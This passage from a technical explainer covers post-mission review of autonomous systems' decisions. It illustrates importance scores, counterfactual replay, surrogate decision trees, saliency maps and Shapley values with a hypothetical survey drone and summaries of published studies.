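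Nearly all of the 0.43 comes from the low value of returning, which was never close to being chosen. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions and would never consider the worst. If the planner had also evaluated "land on the water" at 0.02 on both occasions, the importance of minute 12 would rise from 0.03 to 0.58 and that of minute 31 only to 0.61, although the gap between the top two options would be unchanged on each occasion.

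Amir and Amir tested their measure with the game Ms. Pac-Man. Their program ran 50 simulated games for each of three computer players, picked five important moments at least 50 game steps apart, and showed each in a 40-step clip. The drone would need a similar spacing rule, or its five most important decisions might all come from the same second. The researchers then showed 40 people clips of two players and asked which one they would want to play for them. The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with the selected clips as with clips from the beginning of the game, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

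In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version that avoided similar clips helped further when the two players were hard to tell apart. But people's confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may have thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it left out. The experiments tested whether people could judge a player's general ability, which is easier than finding a particular bad decision in a two-hour flight.

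A more fundamental problem is that the values come from the system under review. Amir and Amir point out that a poor player may not recognise which moments matter. If the drone's camera had missed a vessel entirely at minute 47, the planner would have rated its options as if the vessel weren't there, and the moment might have scored close to zero. Amir and Amir propose combining the estimates of several agents. An engineer could also recalculate the values after landing, using the patrol boat's video.

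Some systems produce no action values for a reviewer to compare. The rule-based Minecraft assistant selects a branch without scoring the others, and a language-model agent usually produces no numerical estimate of each action's value. A reviewer can instead compare two versions of the software, an approach close to that of *I Don't Think So*, which summarises disagreements between agents. After an update, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and review the moments where their choices differed.

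### How many good options remain

The British simulation company NSC and Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, have also suggested tracking how many good options the decision-maker still has. For the drone, a program could count the options whose value is within 0.10 of the best, which gives three at minute 12 and two at minute 31. The cutoff is arbitrary, and lowering it to 0.05 would reduce the count at minute 31 to one.

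The count is most useful over a longer period. Suppose that at minute 70 the battery is so low that returning is the only good option, and the drone returns. That decision was correct, so a reviewer who examined only that moment would find nothing wrong. But if the count fell from two at minute 31 to one at minute 45, the reviewer has a reason to look at the detour to B, which used up the battery. A falling count doesn't prove the detour was a mistake, since any flight has fewer options as its battery runs down. The reviewer would have to compare the fall with those on other flights of the same length.

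### The decisions nobody flagged

Each method tends to flag the faults that its designers anticipated, that its training flights prepared it to detect or that the drone itself could recognise. Combining several methods helps, but all of them can miss a fault in the classifier because they may all rely on its output. Automated selection can also differ from what an experienced person would choose. Gluck and his co-authors at the US Air Force Research Laboratory describe a prototype that identifies points to discuss in a debrief. In early comparisons, the output of their wider planning system was often, but not always, comparable to human work.

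To estimate how many faulty decisions a list of flagged segments has missed, a reviewer has to check some of the segments it left out. Suppose the software divides the flight into 720 ten-second segments and flags 40, and the reviewer finds a faulty decision in 12 of those. The reviewer then watches 60 segments chosen at random from the other 680, which takes ten minutes, and finds faults in 3, or 5%. If that rate holds for all 680, about 34 of them are faulty, and the software flagged only 12 of about 46 faulty segments.

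With just 60 segments, that estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 1% to 14%, or between 7 and 95 missed segments. Even if all 60 segments were sound, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. But the reviewer can add samples from later flights, and each missed fault can suggest a new rule. Mixing the random segments with the flagged ones and hiding which is which also helps keep the reviewer from going easier on the unflagged ones.

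Including random segments also helps protect the reviewer from drawing false conclusions about causes. The Marine Corps tool could warn instructors that an approved fire mission would endanger friendly troops, but the debrief left the problem out if the trainees fixed it in time. That saves time in training, but a reviewer who sees only failures can't tell how they differ from the occasions when things went well. Suppose the radio link was weak in 9 of the 12 faulty segments and 45 of the 60 random ones. That is 75% of each group, so the weak link doesn't distinguish the faulty decisions from the rest of the flight, but a reviewer who saw only the faulty segments could easily blame it.

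## Finding the cause of a decision by running it again with changed inputs

An engineer can test whether the weak radio link at minute 31 made the drone leave vessel A by rerunning the drone's software on the recorded inputs from that moment, with a strong link in place of the weak one. The engineer then checks whether the software still chooses to go to B. This method, called counterfactual replay, can settle the question, which comparing segments of the flight can't. The full procedure has six steps.

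1. Restore the software to its recorded state at the decision point.
2. Run the decision with nothing changed and confirm that the software chooses the recorded action.
3. Change one input and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the decision again.
5. Compare the choices. If they differ, the input was a cause, in the sense that the software would have acted differently with the other value.
6. Put the input back, do the same for each of the others, and then change them two at a time.

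Investigators can rerun a decision with changed inputs without understanding how the software works inside, so the method works on a neural network as well as on a set of rules. They need a copy of the software that runs without the system's motors and radio, and a record complete enough to restart the software from.

### Debrief

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described a program called Debrief that used this method to examine a simulated fighter pilot's decisions after a mission. The pilot, TacAir-Soar, was a large collection of if-then rules, and a typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings. Johnson thought a list of those firings would be a poor explanation because it would give too much detail about the programming and too little about the reasons. Debrief instead looked for features of the situation whose absence would have changed the pilot's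 choice.

In his example, the pilot is flying a patrol loop when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. An early-warning plane confirms it is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, a person selects the line "I started using my weapons" from Debrief's summary of the mission and asks for the reason.

Debrief begins by rebuilding the situation from attributes it stored during the mission. At each decision, it recorded the attributes that had changed since the previous decision. The developers had to specify which attributes to store and which decisions people might ask about. They didn't have to describe how the pilot used the attributes, because Debrief determined that by experiment.

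Debrief then reruns the decision with nothing changed. It runs the pilot's own rules on a copy of the recalled situation, disconnected from the battlefield simulator, and checks whether they select the use of weapons again. This check is necessary because Debrief stored each situation only after the pilot had selected an action, and by then the action might have altered the situation. For example, if the pilot had just fired its last missile, the stored situation would have no missiles left. A pilot restarted from that record wouldn't fire, so comparing its run with later ones would be useless. When the check fails, Debrief also recalls the preceding situation and looks for a combination of the two in which the pilot makes the recorded choice.

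Once the decision recurs, Debrief removes attributes one by one. If the pilot chooses a different action without an attribute, that attribute was a reason for the decision. If the attribute is itself an object with several properties, as the enemy aircraft is, Debrief tests those properties too. Debrief ran seven simulations to explain the decision to use weapons, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. The conditions it identified included the pilot's knowledge that the aircraft was hostile, rules of engagement that allowed an attack and the pilot's earlier choice of a path for the interception. Debrief also found that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown towards the enemy and reduced the distance.

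Seven simulations is a small number for such a complicated program, and Debrief kept it low by learning. Both the pilot and Debrief ran on Soar, which stored a general rule after each simulation, linking the result to the features it had depended on. If Debrief then removed an attribute that hadn't affected the result, the stored rule still applied and Debrief didn't need to run another simulation. The same rules could speed up explanations of later missions, though Johnson hadn't yet measured by how much.

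Debrief's main weakness was that Soar's learning couldn't always trace a decision back to the absence of a condition. Debrief might therefore miss that the pilot had acted because no friendly aircraft was nearby. Johnson's remedy was to store an explicit value such as "unknown" for missing information. The survey drone poses a similar problem, since its record for minute 31 shows no human command after the original order. To find out whether a reminder to stay with A would have kept the drone there, an engineer has to add that command to the record and run the decision again, because removing things from the record can't reveal the effect of a missing command.

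Johnson tried Debrief with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that they found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior, although he gives no figures. The reserve pilots often wanted to challenge statements within an explanation, such as the claim that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Johnson therefore extended Debrief to explain the simulated pilot's beliefs. It believed an attack was allowed because it knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from the early-warning plane.

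Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) wrote in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that Debrief had direct access to the pilot's reasoning but was tightly bound to that one agent and slowed it down. They built a separate program that reconstructs the agent's behavior from its log and a description of its design, accepting that the program would have less direct access to the agent's internals. If the design description is wrong, the explanation can be wrong too. A reviewer today can mostly avoid that trade-off by logging during the mission and running a copy of the decision software on another computer after landing.

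### The drone's decision, 100 runs at a time

Debrief's example needed only one run per variant, but the drone's planner simulates random gusts, so a single run could mislead. The engineer first replays decision 9,337 with its recorded random seed, and the drone goes to B, as it did in flight. They then run the decision 100 times with fresh seeds under each of five conditions. The typical values come from earlier flights (0.8 for link quality at this range).

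| Condition | Runs in which the drone goes to B | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 92 | | |
| Typical score for B | 11 | 81 | 73 to 89 |
| Typical link quality | 35 | 57 | 46 to 68 |
| Fuller battery | 90 | 2 | −6 to 10 |
| Less wind | 91 | 1 | −7 to 9 |

Each row's effect is the number in the first row minus the number in that row. Even with the recorded inputs, the drone did something else in 8 runs. That is more than the 3% expected if the recorded margin of 0.06 between B and A were correct, so the true margin was probably a bit smaller.

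The battery's effect of 2 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The standard error of the difference between two proportions, each from 100 runs, is

√(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 points, so the observed difference is only half a standard error. Two batches of 100 runs under identical conditions would differ by 2 points or more over half the time. The engineer would need about 1,600 runs of each condition before a difference of 2 points fell outside the margin of error. At the drone's usual five decisions a second, that takes under six minutes per condition, but an effect of 2 points would hardly matter to anyone. What the 100 runs can't rule out is a battery effect of up to about 10 points.

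The classifier's score and the radio link both clearly affected the decision. Their effects add up to 138 points, more than the 92 points to be explained, so they can't be shares of the decision. The drone usually needed both a high score for B and a weak link to go. An explanation that cited only the score would name the biggest cause but mislead the commander, who would learn nothing about the link and might send the drone out again in the same conditions.

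The replay doesn't show why a weak link has this effect. Perhaps B was closer to the ground station and the planner gives higher scores to options that maintain radio contact, or perhaps someone made a programming mistake. The engineer can narrow this down by comparing the planner's option scores across the runs as well as its choices. If a stronger link raises the score for staying with A but doesn't change the score for B, the engineer can look for the cause in the code that evaluates staying.

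Two inputs can matter together even when neither matters alone. Suppose A was heading out to sea against the wind, and the planner penalized staying with A if the battery was low or the wind was strong. With a fuller battery, the penalty for wind would still apply, and with less wind, the penalty for the battery would still apply. The drone would start to stay with A only if both inputs changed. The engineer should therefore test changing both together before dismissing either one. Four inputs make 6 pairs, but 20 make 190. At 100 runs per pair, testing all 190 would take about an hour.

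The size of the change also matters. If the engineer had raised link quality from 0.4 to just 0.45, the effect might have been too small to notice. Rerunning the decision at several values between 0.4 and the one the engineer tried would show roughly the link quality at which the drone stops leaving A, which is probably what an operator most wants to know.

### Behaviour trees

Many robots and video game characters run on behaviour trees, branching structures that the software repeatedly works through from left to right. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action. Some branching points stop at the first child that fails, and others at the first that succeeds. The path through the tree doesn't always reveal the cause of an action, because a condition along that path may depend on something the robot did much earlier.

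*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents software that automates the search for causes. During the mission, the software stores every change in the robot's variables and the result of every part of the behaviour tree that runs. It builds a map of what can influence what from the tree's structure and the developers' description of how the variables affect one another. When someone asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the software restores the robot's recorded state at that moment, tries every other value of each variable that could have influenced the choice (dividing continuous variables into steps), and works out the consequences.

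In their example, a robot is leading a memory exercise, and a caregiver asks why it ended the session instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration level was 0.8, which moves the search to earlier causes.

The software tries pairs of variables only if no single change produces the alternative, and it stops at the smallest number of changes that works. This keeps explanations short, but a search with that rule would never have tried the drone's battery and wind together, because changing the score for B was enough by itself.

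Love and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot. They ran the robot from a default starting state, ran it again with one variable changed, and asked the software to explain the first difference in the robot's behavior. The change affected behavior in 687 of 1,800 cases on randomly generated trees and in 196 of 200 cases in the memory exercise, which had 26 variables. Whenever the behavior changed, the software listed the changed variable as a cause. Two language models given the same information identified it in 6% to 53% of the memory-exercise explanations, depending on the model and the prompt. Both were small models that ran on a single computer, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed system might do better.

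The perfect score shows that the search works under favourable conditions. The simulated user followed the same rules that the search had been given, and a fixed seed removed the randomness. The method assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same result, so it couldn't handle the drone's planner without changes. A hit also meant only that the planted cause was somewhere on the list, and in the memory exercise the lists averaged about 10 explanations, with a maximum of 37. If the developers' description leaves out a connection between two variables, the search can miss every cause that acts through it.

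### When other agents react

The drone's decision is fairly easy to replay because vessel B doesn't respond while the planner is computing. Decisions in traffic are harder to replay because drivers continually respond to one another. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that explains a self-driving car's decisions by varying everything the other vehicles do. CEMA rolls a simulated drive back to a moment before the action in question and simulates 100 ways it could have continued. In each one, the other vehicles follow goals and paths drawn from a prediction model. The car repeats its action in some continuations and does something else in the rest.

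To find the purpose of the action, CEMA then compares the car's average outcomes, such as journey time and collisions, with and without the action. To find what triggered the action, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from the other vehicles' behavior and ranks the behaviors by their weight in that model. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA found that changing lanes shortened the journey and that the other vehicle's slowing down was a cause of the lane change.

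Gyevnar and colleagues extended this scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave CEMA 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA still identified the same main causes, and the rankings held up with fewer simulations and less accurate predictions. But they judged correctness by comparison with experts' explanations of four scenarios, which is a weaker test than planting a cause. They also asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations. These scored about as well as the best explanations written by other participants, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

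Relying on correlations can also point to the wrong cause. A vehicle that is about to turn right usually slows down first, so the two tend to occur together in the simulated continuations. The statistical model could then attribute the decision to the turn even if the car's planner responded only to the vehicle's speed. An analyst can separate the two by returning to changing one thing at a time and simulating a vehicle that slows down but goes straight on.

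### Changing the action

A reviewer can also change the decision-maker's action, rather than its inputs as in the experiments so far. They could force the drone to stay with A at minute 31 and simulate the rest of the flight. That would help show whether going to B was a good decision, but not why the drone made it. For example, the drone may have left A because of a programming mistake and still found something important at B.

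For learned policies, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an example of each approach. Olson and colleagues studied how small changes to an agent's input, the screen in Atari games, would alter its choice. Amitai and colleagues changed the action instead, showing people videos of what would have happened if a driving agent on a simulated highway had chosen differently.

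The two are easy to confuse because researchers call both "counterfactual". In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated jet to reach and shoot a target while dealing with an enemy. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator built with a video game toolkit. The jet had six possible actions and succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test episodes. The researchers explained its choices with a heatmap, a coloured grid that compares the average reward for each chosen action with the averages for the alternatives. When the jet chose to shoot, shooting earned more than the other actions would have.

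That is evidence that shooting was a good choice on average. It doesn't show which of the jet's 13 inputs led it to shoot, and an average over 1,000 episodes can't show whether a particular shot was a mistake. Comparing the actions the jet chose is even riskier. Kar and colleagues attribute the low reward for decelerating to the jet's vulnerability when it slows down, but the jet may also have slowed down mainly when it was already in trouble. To learn why the jet fired at a given moment, someone would have to recreate the situation, change an input such as the distance to the enemy, and see whether it still fired.

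When a learned policy works from images, there may be no single number to change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) starts instead from the action the user expected, and uses a second learned model to generate an earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. In a user study, these generated situations made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. But according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for learned policies only in simplified settings such as Atari games and Gridworld, where an agent moves around a grid of squares.

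The effects of changing an action are harder to trace when other agents respond to it. Suppose that a second drone was watching vessel C, and that when the first drone left A, the second came over to cover A and lost C. The first drone's decision then caused the loss of C through the second drone's decision. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a method for separating the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions from the part that passes through the state of the world, then dividing the first part among the agents. An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), found that the part passing through other agents is often large. It also states that data alone can't generally determine this part, so the analyst has to assume how chance enters the system. A reviewer who assigns blame on this basis should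 state that assumption.

### How replay can mislead

Changing one input can create a situation that could never occur. The simulated jet's inputs include its heading and its velocity in two directions, and the simulator always makes the jet fly the way it points. If someone changes the heading but not the velocity, the neural network will still produce an action, but that action reveals little about how the jet behaves in flight. It's safer to change an earlier value and recalculate everything that depends on it. For the drone, an engineer could replace camera frame 18,674 with a picture of an ordinary fishing boat and let the classifier score it.

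Running the decision again can also miss a cause when two inputs measure the same thing and only one is changed. Suppose the drone logs both a battery percentage and a voltage, and the engineer changed only the percentage in the "fuller battery" runs. If the planner relies on the voltage, or on whichever reading is worse, the effect of 2 points doesn't show whether the battery mattered. To find out, the engineer has to change both readings together.

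Replaying a single decision needs only the software's inputs, but replaying several minutes of flight also needs a simulated world, which will differ from the real one. *ROCAS* (2024), a paper on finding the causes of self-driving car accidents, describes an earlier tool for drones called RVPlayer, which logs disturbances such as gusts of wind and applies them again during the replay. This suits drones, which mostly react to such disturbances, but is much harder for cars, which have to anticipate what others on the road will do. Even for a drone, the recorded gusts are only right for the route it flew. If the replayed drone stays with A, it will be in a different place from the real one within a minute, and investigators will have to guess the wind there.

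Unrecorded internal state is the hardest problem to notice. Suppose the planner timed how long it had been since a message last reached the ground, and the engineers never logged that timer. The replay would start it at zero. The drone might still go to B in most runs because of the high score, so the replay would appear to reproduce the decision even though the measured effect of the link could be far from the real one. With only three options, the same choice can easily come up for a different reason. Decision 9,336 is a useful check, because the drone was still following A and the replay should choose that too. Comparing the replay's scores with the recorded ones is a stricter check. With the original seed, a faithful replay of decision 9,337 should give 0.58, 0.64 and 0.31 again. If it gives 0.58, 0.61 and 0.31, the drone still goes to B, but the engineer has to find out what is missing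 before anyone relies on the 57 points.

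## Reading reasons from rules, simpler models and attribution maps

An engineer can't always rerun a decision, because the record may lack some internal state or the manufacturer may refuse to hand over a working copy of the software. With hundreds of inputs, the engineer may also not know which one to change first. Reviewers can also look for reasons in the mission record or in the software's rules and weights. Most of these methods are quicker than counterfactual replay, but generally better at suggesting a cause than at confirming one.

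### Traces of rules and plans

A trace is a log of the steps by which software reached its choice. For software built from rules, it's the most direct evidence a reviewer can get. Suppose the survey drone ran on a behaviour tree instead of a planner. Five times a second, the software sends a signal called a tick into the tree, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or "running". The drone's tree has three branches, which the software tries in order until one doesn't fail:

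1. If the battery is below 25%, return.
2. If another vessel scores above 0.70 and link quality is below 0.5, inspect that vessel.
3. Follow the assigned vessel.

At minute 31 the battery was at 38%, so branch 1 failed. Vessel B scored 0.71 and link quality was 0.4, so both conditions in branch 2 succeeded and the drone set off for B. The tick never reached branch 3. If the nodes wrote these entries as they ran, the trace proves that the software took this route through the branches.

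It doesn't prove that the drone would have stayed with A if the link had been strong. Suppose the engineers had added a branch between 2 and 3 that inspects any vessel scoring above 0.65 when the wind is below 10 m/s. With a strong link, branch 2 would not have applied, but the new branch would have sent the drone to B anyway. "It left because the link was weak" would describe the route correctly, but a better radio would not have kept the drone with A.

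Traces are also poor at explaining why something didn't happen. Love and colleagues describe earlier software that answers "What are you doing?" by naming the current node in a running behaviour tree, and "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node above it. It can't answer "Why didn't you stay with A?", because that requires working out what would have sent the tick to branch 3.

The trace also doesn't show why a rule was written. An engineer may have made branch 2 depend on a weak link so that the drone would do something useful while nobody could reach it, or may have typed "below" instead of "above" by mistake. The trace would be the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask the engineer or find the design documents.

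A full trace is too long to read. When the drone is following A, each tick produces about six node results, or more than 200,000 over a two-hour flight. If an agent logs its beliefs and goals, a program can pick out the relevant entries. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window. One explanation is that he believed someone was outside, and another is that he wanted to see who it was. Both can be true, but a reviewer looking for a perception error needs the one about his belief.

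Planners leave a different kind of trace. The drone's planner simulated 900 continuations for decision 9,337 alone, more than anyone would want to read. The states expected to follow from a plan are more useful. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, an agent whose planner lists these states along with each plan. A second component compares them with what the agent observes. When they differ, this component looks for a hidden fact that would explain the difference, and may then choose a new goal.

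A reviewer should distinguish the recorded facts in such an explanation from the inferred causes. If the drone's plan had predicted a battery charge of 45% at minute 31, the shortfall of 7 points would be a recorded fact. Attributing it to a stronger headwind than forecast would be a guess, since a worn battery would produce the same shortfall.

### Surrogate models

A learned policy has no rules to trace, so researchers sometimes train a surrogate model, a simpler and more readable model that imitates it. If the surrogate is a decision tree, the engineer starts with a table that has one row per decision, containing the inputs and the chosen action. A program tries many questions, each about a single input, such as "Is link quality below 0.5?", and keeps the one that best separates the rows by action. It then does the same within each group, until nearly all the rows in each group have the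 same action or the tree reaches a size limit. To explain a decision, the reader follows the answers down the tree.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, did this for software that drives survey boats and underwater vehicles. They collected 5,056 records from 10 simulated missions, each record with five inputs, including the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The tree had to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out, such as surveying or holding position. A rule-based text generator then turned the prediction and the inputs behind it into a sentence.

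The tree was right roughly 90% of the time in simulation, about as often as a neural network. In a trial with two surface boats on the Charles River in Boston, it was right on 99% of 1,331 records. The trial was an easier test, because the boats never had to hold position, which was one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation.

One of the paper's four illustrated explanations was false. The vehicle had already started its survey, but the value of one input led the surrogate to the wrong behaviour. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the real software used an internal state missing from their data. A reviewer with the mission record could catch such errors by discarding any explanation in which the surrogate's action differs from the logged one, but an explanation may still give the wrong reason when the actions match.

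The usual measure of a surrogate is its agreement rate, which researchers also call fidelity:

agreement rate = decisions on which both choose the same action / all decisions compared

*MoËT* (2019), a paper on extracting trees from learned policies, reports this separately from reward, which measures how well the imitation performs the task.

A simpler model can have a high overall agreement rate with the drone and still disagree with it on most critical decisions. Suppose that 35,900 of the drone's 36,000 decisions were routine and 100 were critical. A tree that agrees with the drone on 95% of the routine decisions and 20 of the critical ones has an overall agreement rate of (34,105 + 20)/36,000, or 94.8%. If it had matched all 100 critical decisions, the rate would have been 95.0%.

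A decision tree with no splits that always predicted "follow A" would match 97% of the drone's decisions between its order to follow A and the end of minute 31, but it would be useless for explaining why the drone left.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved that ranking two imitations by their agreement with the original policy can even put the worse one first. In their constructed example, one imitation matches the original at nearly every step but makes a mistake that loses the whole reward. The other disagrees at a substantial share of steps, however long the task, but earns almost as much as the original.

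Their algorithm, VIPER, addresses this by training the tree more heavily on situations where a bad choice would have serious consequences. It weights each situation by the value of the best action minus the value of the worst, the same quantity that Amir and Amir use to select important moments. For the drone, this would give a record from minute 31 about 14 times the weight of one from minute 12 (0.43 against 0.03). VIPER also lets the tree control the system and records what the original policy would have done in the situations that result. This gives the tree examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which the original policy's runs may not contain.

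The resulting trees played the video game Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, although they worked from a list of positions and speeds instead of the screen. Few people could follow hundreds of nodes, but a program can check them. In a simplified version of Pong, the program found a case in which the tree would miss the ball, and Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. They intended the tree to replace the neural network. Once a tree is in control, it is no longer a surrogate, so a trace through it shows how the system made its decision.

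Reviewers who rely on a surrogate should ask for its agreement rate on critical decisions separately, using flights that weren't in its training data. Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the planner can give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose the link was weak whenever the drone was more than 12 km from the ground station, and strong otherwise. A tree could split on distance although the planner responded to link quality, and no record from those flights would show the difference. Love and colleagues warn that surrogates can reflect correlation rather than causation. To separate the two here, an engineer would have to replay a decision with a weak link close to the station.

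### Saliency maps

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a decision. If the input is an image, software can colour each part by its score to make a saliency map. One simple version uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the input and S is the model's output. It measures how quickly the output would change if an input changed slightly.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied this to a simulated aircraft that had to fly around a circular no-fly zone. At each step the agent could turn 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. They calculated the gradient of the best action's value with respect to each input. The no-fly zone's coordinates scored highest while the aircraft passed close to it, and the target scored highest at the end. The researchers interpret this as a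 shift in priorities from safety to reaching the goal.

That interpretation may be right, but the best action's value can change without changing the choice. If an extra point of battery charge raised the value of all three of the drone's options by 0.01, battery charge would get a sizeable score even though it had no effect on what the drone did. The gradient of the difference in value between the top two options would be more informative.

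The no-fly zone also seems to have stayed in the centre of the grid throughout training. If so, its gradient describes the agent's response to a change it had never encountered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that would exclude this case. Under that definition, the scores must predict the effects of changing the inputs, and the changes must produce the kind of states the model was trained to handle.

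A gradient can also be near zero for an input that mattered a great deal. If B's score were so high that a slightly lower one would make no difference, the gradient would miss it. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the real one:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Perturbation maps avoid gradients altogether. Software blurs one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes.

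Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight recognisable objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a model had learned. In one check, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both cases.

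Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights had been randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because much of the numerical ranking changed but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which does not use the model, produces very similar images.

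These checks have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight check depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. Another test is to delete the highlighted regions and see whether the model's output changes. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the results depend on how large the deleted regions are and what replaces them.

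The best-known test of saliency maps for game-playing agents is by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in which researchers had used saliency maps to support claims about agents' behavior. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. They then trained agents on two Atari games and tested three claims of their own by changing the games.

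In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the highlighting didn't move with it. The highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

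In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers tried four ways of falsifying the score, such as fixing it or making it count down. All four changed how many points the agent earned, typically because it died early, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The agent depended on the displayed score, as the maps suggested, but the maps gave almost no indication of how.

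The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, since close enemies seemed more salient. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their salience.

These experiments used one training method and two games, so they don't show that every saliency map is misleading. The Breakout map may even have accurately shown what the network was sensitive to. The mistake was to infer from it that the network was aiming at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention.

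*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps for agents so far as primarily exploratory, and tries to make it more systematic by measuring how agents' attention changes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that a map of a complex network still can't be checked against the truth, because nobody knows the network's true mechanism. They make the same complaint about surrogate models, whose agreement rate only measures how often they match another black box.

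Their answer is a copy of the Atari console whose mechanism is completely known and through which gradients can be computed. It reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. So far they have shown that gradient methods can run on it, but they have tested the results only qualitatively. The copy provides ground truth only about the console and the games' programs, so a method that passed there might still fail on a neural network that plays the games.

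### Shapley values

Replaying decision 9,337 gave effects of 81 points for B's classifier score and 57 for the weak link, which together are too large to be shares of the same decision. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the result into shares that add up to it. Each input's share is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could change from typical to recorded values.

The score and the link can be taken in only two orders. The replays provide three of the four numbers needed, and the fourth, for when both are typical, is invented here. Battery and wind keep their recorded values throughout.

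| Score for B | Link quality | Runs out of 100 in which the drone goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 3 |
| Recorded | Typical | 35 |
| Typical | Recorded | 11 |
| Recorded | Recorded | 92 |

If the score changes first, it adds 35 − 3 = 32 points. If it changes second, it adds 92 − 11 = 81. Its Shapley value is the average, 56.5. The link adds 8 points if it changes first and 57 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 32.5. The two values add up to 89, the difference between 92 and 3.

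With n inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the result when the inputs in S have their recorded values and the rest have typical ones.

The two Shapley values are averages, so they don't show how the inputs worked together. A drone in which the score always added 56.5 points and the link always added 32.5 would have the same Shapley values. But with a typical link, that drone would still go to B in about 60 runs out of 100, compared with 35 for the real one. Anyone deciding whether to fix the radio therefore needs the table rather than the Shapley values.

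The shares also depend on what counts as typical, so a report should state the baseline. Adding up to the correct total is no evidence that the shares are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to produce that total pass such a test automatically.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every combination of inputs, which means 16 combinations for four inputs and more than a million for 20. Unlike the other methods here, Shapley values therefore need many runs, so software usually estimates them. The most common family of estimates is called SHAP.

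To save time, an engineer may apply SHAP to a surrogate, but the scores then describe the surrogate rather than the system itself. Gavriilidis and colleagues did this and also read the inputs directly from their tree. For the false explanation, the tree had used three inputs, but SHAP credited only one. Neither method tested the vehicles' own software. By contrast, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which concerns language models, treats SHAP scores as correlational. It tests them by altering features inside the language model itself, not in the smaller model that the scores describe.

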